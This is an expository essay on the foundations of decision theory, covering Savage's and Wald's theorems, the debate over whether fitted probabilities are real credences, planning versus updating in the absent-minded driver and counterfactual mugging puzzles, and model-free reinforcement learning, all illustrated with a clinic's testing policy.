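Leonard Savage published his theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. He began with states, outcomes and an agent's preferences among acts, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to states. Roughly, an agent prefers one act to another if it would choose the first when offered only those two. Savage imposed seven axioms on these preferences.

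1. The agent can rank any two acts, and if she prefers a to b and b to c, she prefers a to c.
2. She follows the sure-thing principle, so she ignores states in which two acts give the same outcome.
3. If she prefers one outcome to another, she also prefers to receive it in place of the other in any event that she does not treat as impossible.
4. If she would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, she would do so whatever the prize.
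5. She is not indifferent among all outcomes.
6. If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into events so small that changing an act's outcome in any one of them would not upset the preference.
7. A technical condition extends the result to acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

Critics have attacked several of these, and the choices that Daniel Ellsberg described, in which people favour bets with known odds, violate the second.

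Suppose the clinic's physician can bet on one of two events for the same prize: the next patient is sick, or a spinner stops in a marked part of its dial. She bets on the patient when the marked part is a tenth of the dial, bets on the spinner when it is a quarter, and is indifferent when it is a fifth. If she also treats equal parts of the dial alike, a probability of 0.2 for sickness fits her choices. The fourth axiom ensures that a different prize would give the same number, and the sixth ensures that there are always events fine enough to serve as the spinner.

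Savage proved that an agent who satisfies the axioms prefers a to b exactly when

Σ P(s) · u(a(s)) > Σ P(s) · u(b(s)), summed over all states s,

for some probability function P and utility function u. (The sums become integrals when there are too many states to list.) Only one P will do, and u is fixed apart from its zero point and unit. Nobody had to assume that the agent has degrees of belief, or that she multiplies anything.

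The second axiom also yields a form of updating. Let each state settle both whether the patient is sick and what the test says, and take two acts that differ only after a positive result. The states with a negative result cancel, so the agent's preference depends on the sign of

Σ P(s) · [u(a(s)) − u(b(s))], summed over the states with a positive result.

As in the clinic's comparison of policies, these weights give the acts the same ranking as the posterior would. A dynamically consistent agent keeps that ranking after she learns the result, so she chooses as if she had conditionalised.

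### Policies that no other policy dominates

Savage's agent has to rank every conceivable act, while the nurse has only a card. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem assumes much less. It starts from a policy's expected loss in each state, which can be calculated without a prior. Suppose the policy is to treat only after a positive result. A sick patient tests negative 10% of the time, and leaving her untreated loses 10, so the expected loss if the patient is sick is 0.1 × 10 = 1. A healthy patient tests positive 10% of the time, and treating her loses 2, so the expected loss if the patient is healthy is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

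| Policy | Loss if sick | Loss if healthy | Prior probabilities of sickness for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat always | 0 | 2 | 0.643 and above |
| Treat never | 10 | 0 | 0.022 and below |
| Treat only if positive | 1 | 0.2 | 0.022 to 0.643 |
| Treat only if negative | 9 | 1.8 | none |

One policy dominates another if it loses no more in any state and less in at least one. Treating only after a positive result dominates treating only after a negative one. That leaves three policies, none of which dominates another, because any that does better for the sick does worse for the healthy. Statisticians call a policy admissible if no other policy dominates it.

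Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, considered all the policies that are Bayes-optimal under some prior. He showed that, under weak conditions, for any policy outside this class there is one inside it that loses no more in any state. Someone choosing a policy can therefore search only among Bayes-optimal ones without accepting a greater loss in any state.

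The reason is geometrical. Each policy corresponds to a point whose horizontal coordinate is its loss if the patient is sick and whose vertical coordinate is its loss if she is healthy. The clinic can also reach the points between policies by choosing among them at random, so the reachable points fill a parallelogram with the four policies at its corners. The undominated points lie on its lower-left boundary, which runs from "always" at (0, 2) through "only if positive" at (1, 0.2) to "never" at (10, 0).

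Pick any point on that boundary. No reachable point lies below and to the left of it, because such a point would dominate it. The parallelogram has no dents, so one can draw a straight line through the chosen point that keeps all the reachable points on one side and the whole region below and to the left on the other. Every such line has the form

p · (loss if sick) + (1 − p) · (loss if healthy) = constant,

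with p between 0 and 1. All points on it have the same expected loss under a prior of p, and no reachable point has a lower one. So the chosen policy is Bayes-optimal under p, and p is just the slope of a line in disguise.

"Only if positive" is at a corner, where many lines fit. The steepest runs along the edge to "always". Compared with "always", "only if positive" loses 1 unit more if the patient is sick and 1.8 less if she is healthy, so p/(1 − p) is 1.8 and p is 9/14, or 0.643. The flattest runs along the edge to "never", which loses 9 units more than "only if positive" if she is sick and 0.2 less if she is healthy, so p is 1/46, or 0.022. Every prior between these values makes the same card optimal. A clinic would reveal more about its prior if it tossed a coin for each patient to decide whether to treat her regardless or follow the card. Its losses would be (0.5, 1.1), in the middle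 of the edge to "always", and only a prior of exactly 9/14 makes that policy optimal.

Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, state that with finitely many states and finite losses, every admissible policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior. Conversely, a Bayes-optimal policy is admissible if its prior gives every state a positive probability. Without this condition, a Bayes-optimal policy can be inadmissible. Suppose a free leaflet would halve the loss for sick patients whom the clinic sends home. Someone with a prior of zero for sickness is indifferent between sending patients home with the leaflet and without it, although including the leaflet is the dominant policy of the two.

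With infinitely many states, an admissible policy need not be optimal under any prior. For example, an agent might use one noisy reading to estimate a quantity that could be any number, where the errors follow a bell curve and the penalty is the squared error. No rule dominates reporting the reading, yet no prior makes that rule optimal, because a prior would shift the estimate towards the values it makes more probable. Bayes-optimal rules approach this rule as the prior becomes more spread out, but a limit of Bayes-optimal rules can be inadmissible. Charles Stein showed that the same rule is dominated when an agent estimates three or more such quantities together.

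Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, restored an exact match by enlarging the number system. They allow a prior to give some states an infinitesimal probability, which is positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. A policy is then admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal, among ordinary policies, under some prior that gives every state at least an infinitesimal probability. Such a prior is a mathematical device, and it would be strange to claim that every agent with an admissible policy believes it.

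Even in simpler problems, the prior serves mainly as proof that no other policy is better. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) call it a certificate of optimality. They compare four kinds of admissibility, none of which contains another, and each has its own kind of certificate. For one kind of admissibility, an agent can reach the boundary of the achievable losses without an explicit prior. It does this by a method called approachability, in which it chooses repeatedly and steers its average loss towards a target.

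An argument that circulates on online forums combines Wald's result with the algebra from the clinic example. Suppose an agent's policy is efficient, meaning that no alternative would serve its goal better in one possible world without serving it worse in another. By Wald's result, the policy then maximises a weighted sum for some set of weights on the worlds. The algebra shows that each act the policy prescribes is also the best one after conditionalising on the observation.

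This claim would be weak if the observer could also choose which goal to attribute to the agent. A nurse who treats only after negative results is efficient if she wants sick patients to go untreated. The observer could also say that she likes treating people whose slips read "negative", whether or not they are sick. The claim is stronger when the agent makes several decisions on different evidence. Suppose the nurse treats after a positive blood test but also after a negative breath test, although both tests are reliable. The first habit fits a goal that favours treating the sick over treating the healthy, while the second fits only a goal that favours treating the healthy. If she has real preferences about treatment and health, no single goal explains both habits.

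### Agents that must answer every offer

The nurse's card reveals only a range because it records the answer to one question. *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) shows what happens when an agent has to answer every such question. The agent faces an uncertain event and a stream of contracts, each of which lists a reward or penalty for every possible result. The agent must find each contract acceptable, rejectable or both, and it finds a contract acceptable exactly when it finds the reverse contract rejectable. Any positive multiple of an acceptable contract must also be acceptable, and so must the sum of any two acceptable contracts. A contract that can never bring a penalty is acceptable, and one that is certain to bring a penalty is not.

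From these conditions they derive a unique set of probabilities, such that the agent accepts every contract with a positive expected reward and rejects every contract with a negative one. As in Wald's theorem, the probabilities describe a boundary, here the one between acceptable and unacceptable contracts. Suppose a contract pays 4 if the next patient is sick and costs 1 if she is healthy, and the agent would accept it at a slightly higher payment but refuse it at a slightly lower one. The agent's implicit probability of sickness is then 0.2, the only value that makes the contract's expected reward zero. Sunehag and Hutter's axioms are much simpler than Savage's because, unlike him, they take the utilities as given, in the form of rewards.

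They also define conditional probabilities by the agent's choices. To find the agent's probabilities given a positive result, they offer it contracts that are void if the result is negative. An agent with the clinic's figures is indifferent to such a contract if it pays 4 when the patient is sick and costs 9 when she is healthy, because 0.18 × 4 equals 0.08 × 9. This indifference implies odds of 9 to 4 that she is sick, or a probability of 0.692. Their result extends to an agent that takes a finite series of actions which may affect what it observes. After any history, its preferences match those of an agent that maximises expected reward under probabilities conditional on that history.

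Sunehag and Hutter call these probabilities implicit because the decision maker could be "a human, a dog, a computer or just a set of rules", and its workings might be described quite differently. They also say that an agent with a single task may not need even implicit probabilities. For example, an agent choosing between two pizza companies that differ only in punctuality just needs to believe that one is on time more often. Their theorem applies to agents that can respond sensibly to every possible reward structure, which few real agents can do.

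### Whether the fitted probability belongs to the agent

In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg deny that theorems like Savage's can tell us what credences are or why they should obey the laws of probability. They argue that being able to represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic doesn't make it a human teller. In a second example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility and satisfies Savage's axioms. If he acquired the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but kept all his old preferences among acts, the theorem would still attribute his old probabilities and utilities to him, though neither would match his new beliefs and desires.

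Meacham and Weisberg add that a theorist can fit the same preferences with numbers that are not probabilities. Their example replaces each probability p with 1/(1 − p) − 2 and adjusts the decision rule to match. The physician's 0.2 becomes −0.75, and her 0.692 becomes 1.25. Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, likewise stresses that Savage's uniqueness result holds only relative to a decision rule and to assumptions about the functions it uses.

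This example is less damaging than it looks. The odds in favour of an event are p/(1 − p), which equals 1/(1 − p) − 1, so the new numbers are the odds plus one. An agent that stored and revised them would be using explicit probabilities in an unusual notation. Lyle Zynda goes further, holding that all scales with the same ordering describe the same beliefs and that only the ordering is real. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this discards too much, since we could no longer say that someone thinks one event much more likely than another. The Holmes case is harder to dismiss because the beliefs themselves differ.

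Moving from "she chooses as if her credence were 0.2" to "her credence is 0.2" requires a further premise. Elliott says the usual candidate is preference functionalism, the view that having a certain credence is largely a matter of having certain preferences. David Lewis and Donald Davidson are associated with a more ambitious claim, that someone who knew all the physical facts could work out what any agent believes and desires. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson dispute Lewis and Davidson's argument for this claim in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*. Elliott is sympathetic to preference functionalism but doubts that Savage's theorem is enough to establish it, because the theorem assigns probabilities only to sets of states and so leaves out an agent's opinions about her own future actions and the outcomes that depend on them.

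Meacham and Weisberg pose a dilemma for anyone who equates credences with the fitted probabilities. If this is a claim about real people, the evidence is against it. Many shoppers will cross town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, and psychologists have also found systematic violations of the axioms. If equating the two is a definition, it makes the norm of maximising expected utility empty, because anyone who has credences in this sense automatically satisfies it.

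A behaviourist can drop the claim about credences and say only that an agent ought to choose as if she maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this "just gives up the game". The as-if conclusion amounts to the premise that preferences should satisfy the axioms, so the theorem adds nothing to the argument.

That is a serious objection to using the theorem as a foundation for a theory of belief, but it matters much less to the question of whether an agent has to carry out the calculation. If the as-if norm requires only that an agent satisfy the axioms, the agent can comply through habit, training or a very long card. Wald's theorem is also less open to the charge that it adds nothing. It assumes only that nothing dominates the policy, and it is not obvious beforehand that every such policy in a finite problem must be optimal under some prior.

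### The same choices from different credences

A further difficulty is that an observer may be unable to infer an agent's credences from its choices, even if the agent really has credences and maximises expected utility with respect to them. Savage's representation assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Without that assumption, different probabilities can fit the same choices if the utilities are adjusted to compensate. The clinic's physician has a prior of 0.2 that a patient is sick, and assigns a loss of 10 to leaving a sick patient untreated and 2 to treating a healthy one. A colleague has a prior of 0.5 and assigns losses of 4 and 3.2. The products of probability and loss are the same for both, 2 for the sick and 1.6 for the healthy. The two therefore assign the same expected loss to every policy in the clinic, and would still agree if the laboratory introduced a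 new test.

Observing a richer set of choices would not always let us tell such people apart. Suppose a patient's credence that he is sick is 0.2, and money is worth twice as much to him if he is, because he would have to pay for a carer. He will pay up to about £33 for a ticket that pays £100 if he is sick, as if his credence were 1/3. After a positive test his credence is 0.692, but he bets as if it were 0.818. An observer who assumes that £100 is worth the same to him either way will find that he satisfies Savage's axioms and that his betting odds obey Bayes' rule, but will infer the wrong prior and posterior. The unique probability in Savage's theorem is 1/3 before the test, although his credence is 0.2.

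The natural fix is to describe outcomes more fully, so that "£100 while sick" and "£100 while healthy" are different outcomes with different utilities. But Savage also needs constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state, and no act can give someone "£100 while sick" in a state where he is healthy. Thoma calls constant acts the most controversial of Savage's assumptions and points out that they include an act that makes one very happy even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow.

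Sunehag and Hutter describe a similar freedom for learning agents. Suppose an agent could be in either of two environments, one with a maximum reward of 10 and the other with a maximum of 2. One agent gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 and maximises its expected reward. Another gives them 0.556 and 0.444 and maximises the expected fraction of the maximum reward. They choose the same policy because the differences in probability and goal cancel. Sunehag and Hutter note that the two criteria diverge once the agents update, so later behaviour can distinguish these agents. The patient's preferences never reveal his probabilities, because his factor of two stays the same.

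A behaviourist may reply that the difference doesn't matter, because both descriptions fit everything the patient will ever choose. This is a good answer if the aim is to predict or judge his bets, but it fails when somebody uses his probability for another purpose. If a doctor inferred 1/3 from his bets and her treatment threshold were 1/4, she would treat a man who thinks he is probably too healthy to need it. She could avoid this mistake by asking him how likely he thinks he is to be sick. Meacham and Weisberg emphasise that beliefs are connected with emotion, perception and memory as well as with preference, so betting behaviour isn't the only evidence about them.

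### Explanation and advice

Mentalists object that an as-if model neither explains choices nor guides them. Suppose we say that a physician treats a patient because her credence is above the threshold. On the behaviouristic reading, her credence summarises her preferences, including her preference for treating in cases like this one, so the explanation seems to be that she treats because she prefers to. Okasha accepts this point about explanation and concludes that the mentalistic reading is preferable for descriptive purposes.

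Thoma reports the argument that summarising many preferences with a single probability function and a single utility function makes an agent more intelligible, even if neither function is in her head. An observer who has fitted a probability of 0.2 to a physician's choices under several different losses can predict what she will do under another. In a separate paper, *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, Thoma (2021) argues that even people who want explanations in terms of ordinary beliefs and desires should read the preferences in decision-theoretic models behaviourally. Still, a summary of the physician's choices does not show how she will behave if she is tired or misled about the test. Predicting that requires some knowledge of how she makes her choices.

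The complaint about guidance is harder to answer. Thoma explains in her survey that, on this reading, the instruction to maximise expected utility is in one sense meaningless. An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms already follows it by acting on them, and an agent whose preferences violate the axioms has no utility function to maximise. The only advice left is to have coherent preferences. An agent who can introspect her own credences and desires can get more out of the theory, because she can calculate which act is best before she has any preference about it.

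Yet Okasha holds that normative work needs the behaviouristic reading, and the nurse's case suggests why one might agree. If rationality required credences, she would be irrational for lacking them, however well she treated her patients. The theory can also guide her indirectly, through the ministry official who works out her card.

But the official does need the 0.2, the proportion of patients who are sick, or some substitute for it. Requiring consistency and avoiding dominated policies rules out only one of the clinic's four policies. A nurse who treated everyone or no one would be as coherent as one who followed the card, but she would lose more than four times as much where one patient in five is sick. To choose well among the other three policies, somebody has to estimate how common the disease is or observe what happens to the patients.

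## The case for choosing a complete plan before the evidence arrives

A ministry official who accepts that one patient in five is sick can finish her reasoning before the clinic opens. She calculates the expected loss of each policy, chooses the best one, and keeps her probability at 0.2 whatever the tests later show. On the planning view, any agent can plan for itself in the same way, using a prior once to choose a policy and then following it without revising any probability.

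### Two ways to solve a decision tree

A decision tree sets out an agent's choices, and the events outside its control, in the order they occur. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer described two ways of solving one in their 1961 textbook *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*. Extensive-form analysis starts with the final choices, replaces each with the expected utility of its best act, and works back to the beginning of the tree. Normal-form analysis lists every complete policy at the outset and picks the one with the highest expected utility.

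Suppose the clinic's test adds a loss of 0.5 units of utility per patient, so the clinic must also decide whether to order it. In the extensive form, the analyst first replaces the choice after each result with the best act's expected loss, which is 0.615 after a positive result and 0.270 after a negative one. Weighting these losses by the probabilities of the results gives the same 0.36 as before, and adding 0.5 for the test gives 0.86. Without the test, the clinic's best act is to treat everyone, with an expected loss of 1.60, so it should order the test.

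The normal form has six policies. Two omit the test and have expected losses of 1.60 and 2.00. The other four are the clinic's original policies with 0.5 added to each loss, and the best of these, treating only after a positive result, has an expected loss of 0.86. The two analyses agree because a policy's expected utility is a sum with one term for each observation, and the only act in each term is the one chosen after that observation.

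According to *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* (2011), this agreement holds for agents who maximise expected utility but can fail for those who don't, including some who distrust their own probabilities. The paper's central notion, subtree perfectness, requires that the best choices in one part of a tree stay the same when that part is considered on its own. Suppose a diner plans to refuse the scones and then choose ice cream over cake. Her plan is subtree perfect if she would also choose ice cream without having been offered scones.

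*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) restates a standard result about agents who never forget what they knew or did. Such an agent's policy is optimal if and only if the agent never reaches a point at which it would rather replace the rest of the policy.

In *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, Hammond requires an agent's results to depend only on which consequences are available, not on the shape of the decision tree. He also requires dynamic consistency, which much of the axiomatic case for Bayes' rule relied on too. With a few further conditions, the agent must then choose as if it maximised expected utility and conditionalised. Hammond cautions that such arguments "do not really justify Bayesian rationality". In his view, they only oblige supporters of rival theories to explain how they would choose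 in sequence. Because his conditions concern behaviour, a planner can satisfy them without actually conditionalising.

### Weights in place of posteriors

After a positive result, the planner can weight each act's losses by 0.18 if the patient is sick and 0.08 if the patient is healthy. As the clinic example showed, dividing both weights by 0.26 to get posterior probabilities would not change which act is better.

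The method also works with more than one test. Suppose the clinic adds a second free test with the same error rates, and the two tests err independently. The weight for a sick patient with two positive results is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162, and the other weights are calculated the same way.

| Results | Weight: sick | Weight: healthy | Loss from treating | Loss from withholding | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
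| Both positive | 0.162 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 1.620 | Treat |
| Positive, then negative | 0.018 | 0.072 | 0.144 | 0.180 | Treat |
| Negative, then positive | 0.018 | 0.072 | 0.144 | 0.180 | Treat |
| Both negative | 0.002 | 0.648 | 1.296 | 0.020 | Withhold |

Conflicting results leave the sick and the healthy in their original ratio of 1 to 4, so the clinic makes the same choice for these patients as it would with no test. It chooses the best act for each combination of results without calculating a posterior, and the losses from these acts add up to 0.324 per patient, a little less than the 0.36 from a single test.

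The planner can fill in this table before any patient arrives, and whoever treats the patients afterwards needs only the first and last columns.

The planner cannot easily drop the prior. With the remote district's prior of 1%, the weights after one positive result are 0.009 and 0.099, and the best act is to withhold treatment.

A plan can still take experience into account, because a policy can assign acts to whole histories as well as to single results. If the official is unsure how common the disease is in a district, she can write on the card that the nurse should stop treating when fewer than a certain number of the first twenty patients turn out to be sick. The official works out beforehand what each possible record would justify, using a prior over the disease's prevalence there. The nurse then only has to count the sick patients and follow the card to respond much as a good Bayesian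 would.

### How many plans there are

A complete plan soon becomes very long, because it has to specify an act for every combination of test results. With k tests that each come out positive or negative, there are 2^k combinations. If there are two acts to choose from, there are 2^(2^k) possible plans.

| Number of tests | Combinations of results | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
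| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10^308 |

The planner can find the best policy for ten tests without scoring the policies one at a time, which no computer could do. The act for one combination of results affects only that combination's term in the sum, so the planner can choose the best act for each combination separately. This takes 1,024 comparisons between two acts, and the chosen acts together make up the best policy.

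An agent can also put off most of this work by keeping its prior and waiting for a patient's ten results. It then needs to calculate only the table's row for those results, and it will choose the act that the complete plan would have assigned. So it can follow the best plan without writing the plan out, and its prior can stay at 0.2 throughout.

This shortcut fails if the act for one observation also affects what happens elsewhere. It does in two well-known puzzles, where planning and stepwise choice seem to lead to different acts.

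### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he misses both, he spends the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

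Without a coin or some other random device, he can only exit every time, for 0, or continue every time, for 1. If he can continue with probability p at each intersection, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now he arrives at an intersection. If he made 900 trips with this policy, he would reach the first intersection 900 times and the second 600 times, so it seems natural for him to have a credence of 0.6 that he is at the first. He reconsiders p for this intersection and any later one. His expected payoff appears to be

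0.6 · (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 · (4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3. By this calculation, switching to 1/3 raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. Yet a driver who continued with probability 1/3 at every intersection would average only 1 per trip.

The driver always knew that he would reach an intersection, so he has learned nothing his plan didn't already account for, and his preferences have not changed since the bar. His credence of 0.6 also depends on the old policy and would change if he adopted a new one. Piccione and Rubinstein show that the only policy that survives this kind of review is to exit with probability 5/9. Evaluated from the bar, that policy is worth about 1.19, less than his original plan.

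Problems like the forgetful driver's can also arise without memory loss. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell with interpreting such problems as being about an organisation whose many agents share its interests and follow the same simple instructions. A ministry that must send the same card to every clinic is in a similar position.

### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, describes a predictor called Omega that never makes mistakes and never lies. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000 only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. You first hear about the game when Omega tells you that the coin has landed tails and asks for the money.

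Judged from before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying simply costs $100. The policy's expected utility shows where the two judgements part:

EU(π) = ½ · U(heads, π(tails)) + ½ · U(tails, π(tails)).

The act after tails, π(tails), appears in both terms, so conditionalising on tails removes a term to which that act contributes $5,000. By contrast, conditionalising on a positive result in the clinic removes only terms that the act after a positive result could not have changed. Brown's argument for conditionalising doesn't apply here, because it assumes that a rule's utility in each world depends only on the act that the rule produces in that world.

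A reader of Nesov's post suggested a more ordinary case. A lottery van stops at your house with two tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. You are out, so a friend buys one for you with $100 of his own money, and it loses. Many people would pay him back, but they might do it to keep the friendship or to get future favours. Nesov rules out both motives in his story by making the encounter unique.

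### Updateless and resolute choice

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a computer program with access to its own source code S and an input X that contains all its memories and sensory data. The program has to choose an output Y. An ordinary Bayesian program would first use X to revise its probabilities for the different worlds it might be in. An updateless program leaves those probabilities alone and uses X only to identify which of its outputs it is choosing. For each possible Y, it considers how all the worlds would go if S returned Y on input X, weights them by their original probabilities, and chooses the Y with the highest expected utility.

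In counterfactual mugging, the program pays when Omega asks for money, because its output affects the heads world through Omega's prediction, and the heads world still has a weight of one half. In Wei Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver*, the program computes the average payoff of the whole trip and exits on one third of its random inputs, as the man in the bar planned to do.

*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) formalises a later version, which scores whole policies instead of single outputs. Before the program looks at any input, it calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs. It then stores the best mapping and needs no more expected-utility calculations. Choosing a whole mapping helps when copies of a program receive different inputs and must coordinate. If two copies win only by giving different answers, one mapping can assign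 a different answer to each copy's input, whereas copies that choose separately might give the same answer.

Edward McClennen defended a related idea in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He contrasts two agents who foresee that they will be tempted to abandon a good plan. A sophisticated agent takes her later choice as given and plans around it. A resolute agent adopts the plan and carries it out, because she regards having adopted it as a reason to follow it.

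Suppose Omega announces its game before the toss. The sophisticated agent knows that she would refuse to pay after tails, so she looks for a way to bind herself. Nesov mentions a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if she doesn't pay. If no such contract is available, she expects to gain nothing. The resolute agent expects $4,950 without a contract.

McClennen's resolute agent keeps dynamic consistency but gives up what he calls separability, the requirement that an agent judge the remainder of a decision tree as she would if it were a new problem. *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* finds that, for a dynamically consistent agent, McClennen's separability is equivalent to subtree perfectness. McClennen doesn't consider giving up separability a loss, because an agent who reaches a later choice with a plan already made is not in the same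 position as someone who starts there.

In Nesov's own version, the agent learns of the game too late to have committed to a plan beforehand. Updateless decision theory still requires her to carry out the plan she would have made, which demands more than keeping to a plan she did make. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, an essay by a sympathiser, suggests that such theories are easier to accept as advice to cooperate with one's past self. Its author places that consideration outside decision theory.

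### Whether an agent should act on what it now knows

Critics say that a rational agent should do what is best given everything she knows at the time. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that this principle does not conflict with the plan in the driver's case. A driver at an intersection can choose only what he does there, although he can expect the same reasoning to lead him to the same choice at the other intersection.

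Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, and has a credence of 0.6 that he is at the first. If he exits now, he gets 4 if he is at the second intersection and 0 otherwise, an expected payoff of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues, his expected payoff is

0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

The driver is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Aumann and colleagues find that this holds generally, and that "one should do what one planned to do". The earlier calculation went wrong because it averaged over visits to intersections. As a comment under Wei Dai's post explains, it counted a trip through both intersections twice, although the driver collects the payoff for that trip only once.

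Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, are not persuaded that this is the only correct way to reason. They ask why a driver who changes his mind now should assume that he won't do the same in identical circumstances later. They also point out that several critics recovered the original plan, but on different assumptions. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, for instance, argues for reformulating the problem so that no trip contains the same decision point twice. He treats the driver as two agents, each equally likely to act first. But in that game one agent might always exit while the other always continues, for an average payoff of 2, which the real driver can't achieve.

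They do not dispute what the driver should plan while he is still in the bar. Their original paper calls commitment to the best initial strategy "obviously the normative rule of behavior". The disagreement is about how he should reason once he is on the road, and he doesn't need to resolve it if he just remembers his plan and follows it.

An absentminded driver who plans ahead can also avoid a dispute about his credences. Schwarz (2008) argues in *The Absentminded Driver* that the paradox depends on the "thirder" answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about someone who wakes once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and can't remember any earlier waking. Thirders give each waking equal weight, while halfers divide each outcome's probability among its wakings. A driver who reasons like a halfer can value his plan at 4/3 both in the bar and on the road.

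Piccione and Rubinstein show that such credences can be costly. Suppose a driver is equally likely to be sent down a route with one intersection or a route with two, and he always continues. At every intersection, somebody offers him a bet that wins $1.10 on the short route and loses $1 on the long one. The halfer has a credence of 1/2 in each route, so he accepts every time. He wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half, an average loss of $0.45 per trip. A planner who compares the policies "always accept" and "always decline" can calculate that loss in advance, without deciding how confident to be at an intersection.

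*The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) gives an example in which credences shift without new information and still do no harm. A car exits with probability 1/2 at each of two indistinguishable intersections, and a passenger can buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both. At the start, the probability of passing both is 1/4, so he should decline a ticket offered then. At an intersection his credence is 1/3, so he should buy. Calculated from the starting probabilities, buying at every intersection he reaches has an expected profit of $5, because he buys two tickets on the trips that win. A plan chosen at the start therefore recommends the same purchases as the revised credence.

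Counterfactual mugging allows no such reconciliation. To pay after tails, an agent has to give weight to a world that she knows is not the actual one. She knows that she is giving up $100 for nothing, she isn't confused about where she is, and she hasn't counted any payoff twice.

Supporters of paying answer that payers do better on average. Schwarz rejects this kind of argument in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a close relative of Wei Dai's theory. He considers a predictor that puts a million dollars in a transparent box only for people who will take that box and leave another containing $1,000. People who take one box usually end up richer, but anyone who can see both amounts gets $1,000 more by taking both. Schwarz holds that taking both is rational and that the predictor rewards irrationality. One can say the same of Omega, in which case the $4,950 shows only that it is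 good to be the kind of person who pays.

Defenders reply that nobody can be that kind of person and also refuse when the moment comes. This is true if Omega is infallible, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should put her disposition or her act first.

A symmetrical version of the game strengthens the argument against the critic. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if you would have paid after the other result. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 whatever happens, while someone who always refuses gains nothing. Refusing is therefore a dominated policy. It isn't dominated in the original game, because refusers are $100 better off after tails.

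Critics can accept the $9,900 without giving up their principle. If an agent knows that she would act the same way after heads and after tails, she can treat her payment now as settling what she would have done in the other case, and so decide to pay based only on what she currently knows. Raising the price after tails to $200 weakens the link between the two choices, since she might then pay in one case and refuse in the other. The original game is still a cleaner test of whether she should give weight to a possibility that her evidence has ruled out.

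An agent who is willing to count worlds that the evidence has ruled out still needs to know how much weight to give them. A commenter on Nesov's post proposed a rival predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the rival has prior probability q of appearing instead of Omega, a policy of paying is worth (1 − q) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth q × $10,000. Paying is better only if q is below about 0.33. Once Omega appears, an agent who conditionalises can ignore the rival, but an updateless agent still has to give the rival's world its original weight.

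Defenders think q is tiny. They may well be right, but this is a judgement about the prior, and they have to make it before meeting either predictor. They also have to decide how much information the prior should include. If Omega had used the millionth digit of π instead of a coin, an agent planning from complete ignorance would have to assign probabilities to a fact of arithmetic she could have looked up.

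## The case for learning from rewards without probabilities

A ministry official who plans in advance needs a source for the figure that one patient in five is sick. A clinic could manage without that figure by trying both acts on its patients, recording the losses from each, and shifting towards whichever has led to smaller losses. The frequency of the disease would then affect the clinic's choices only through these losses. This is model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns the value of acts or policies without learning how its environment produces rewards.

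### Running averages

Suppose the clinic starts out knowing nothing about the disease, the test or the costs. It keeps four scores, one for each act after each test result, and each score is the average loss so far. When it uses an act for the nth time after a given result and suffers a loss of L, it sets

new average = old average + (1/n) · (L − old average).

If two of the first four patients it sent home after a positive result were sick, that act's average is 5. If the fifth is sick too, the average rises to 6. The clinic needs only the average and the count, so it can forget the individual patients. If it keeps trying both acts, its averages approach these values:

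| Test result | Treat | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.62 | 6.92 |
| Negative | 1.95 | 0.27 |

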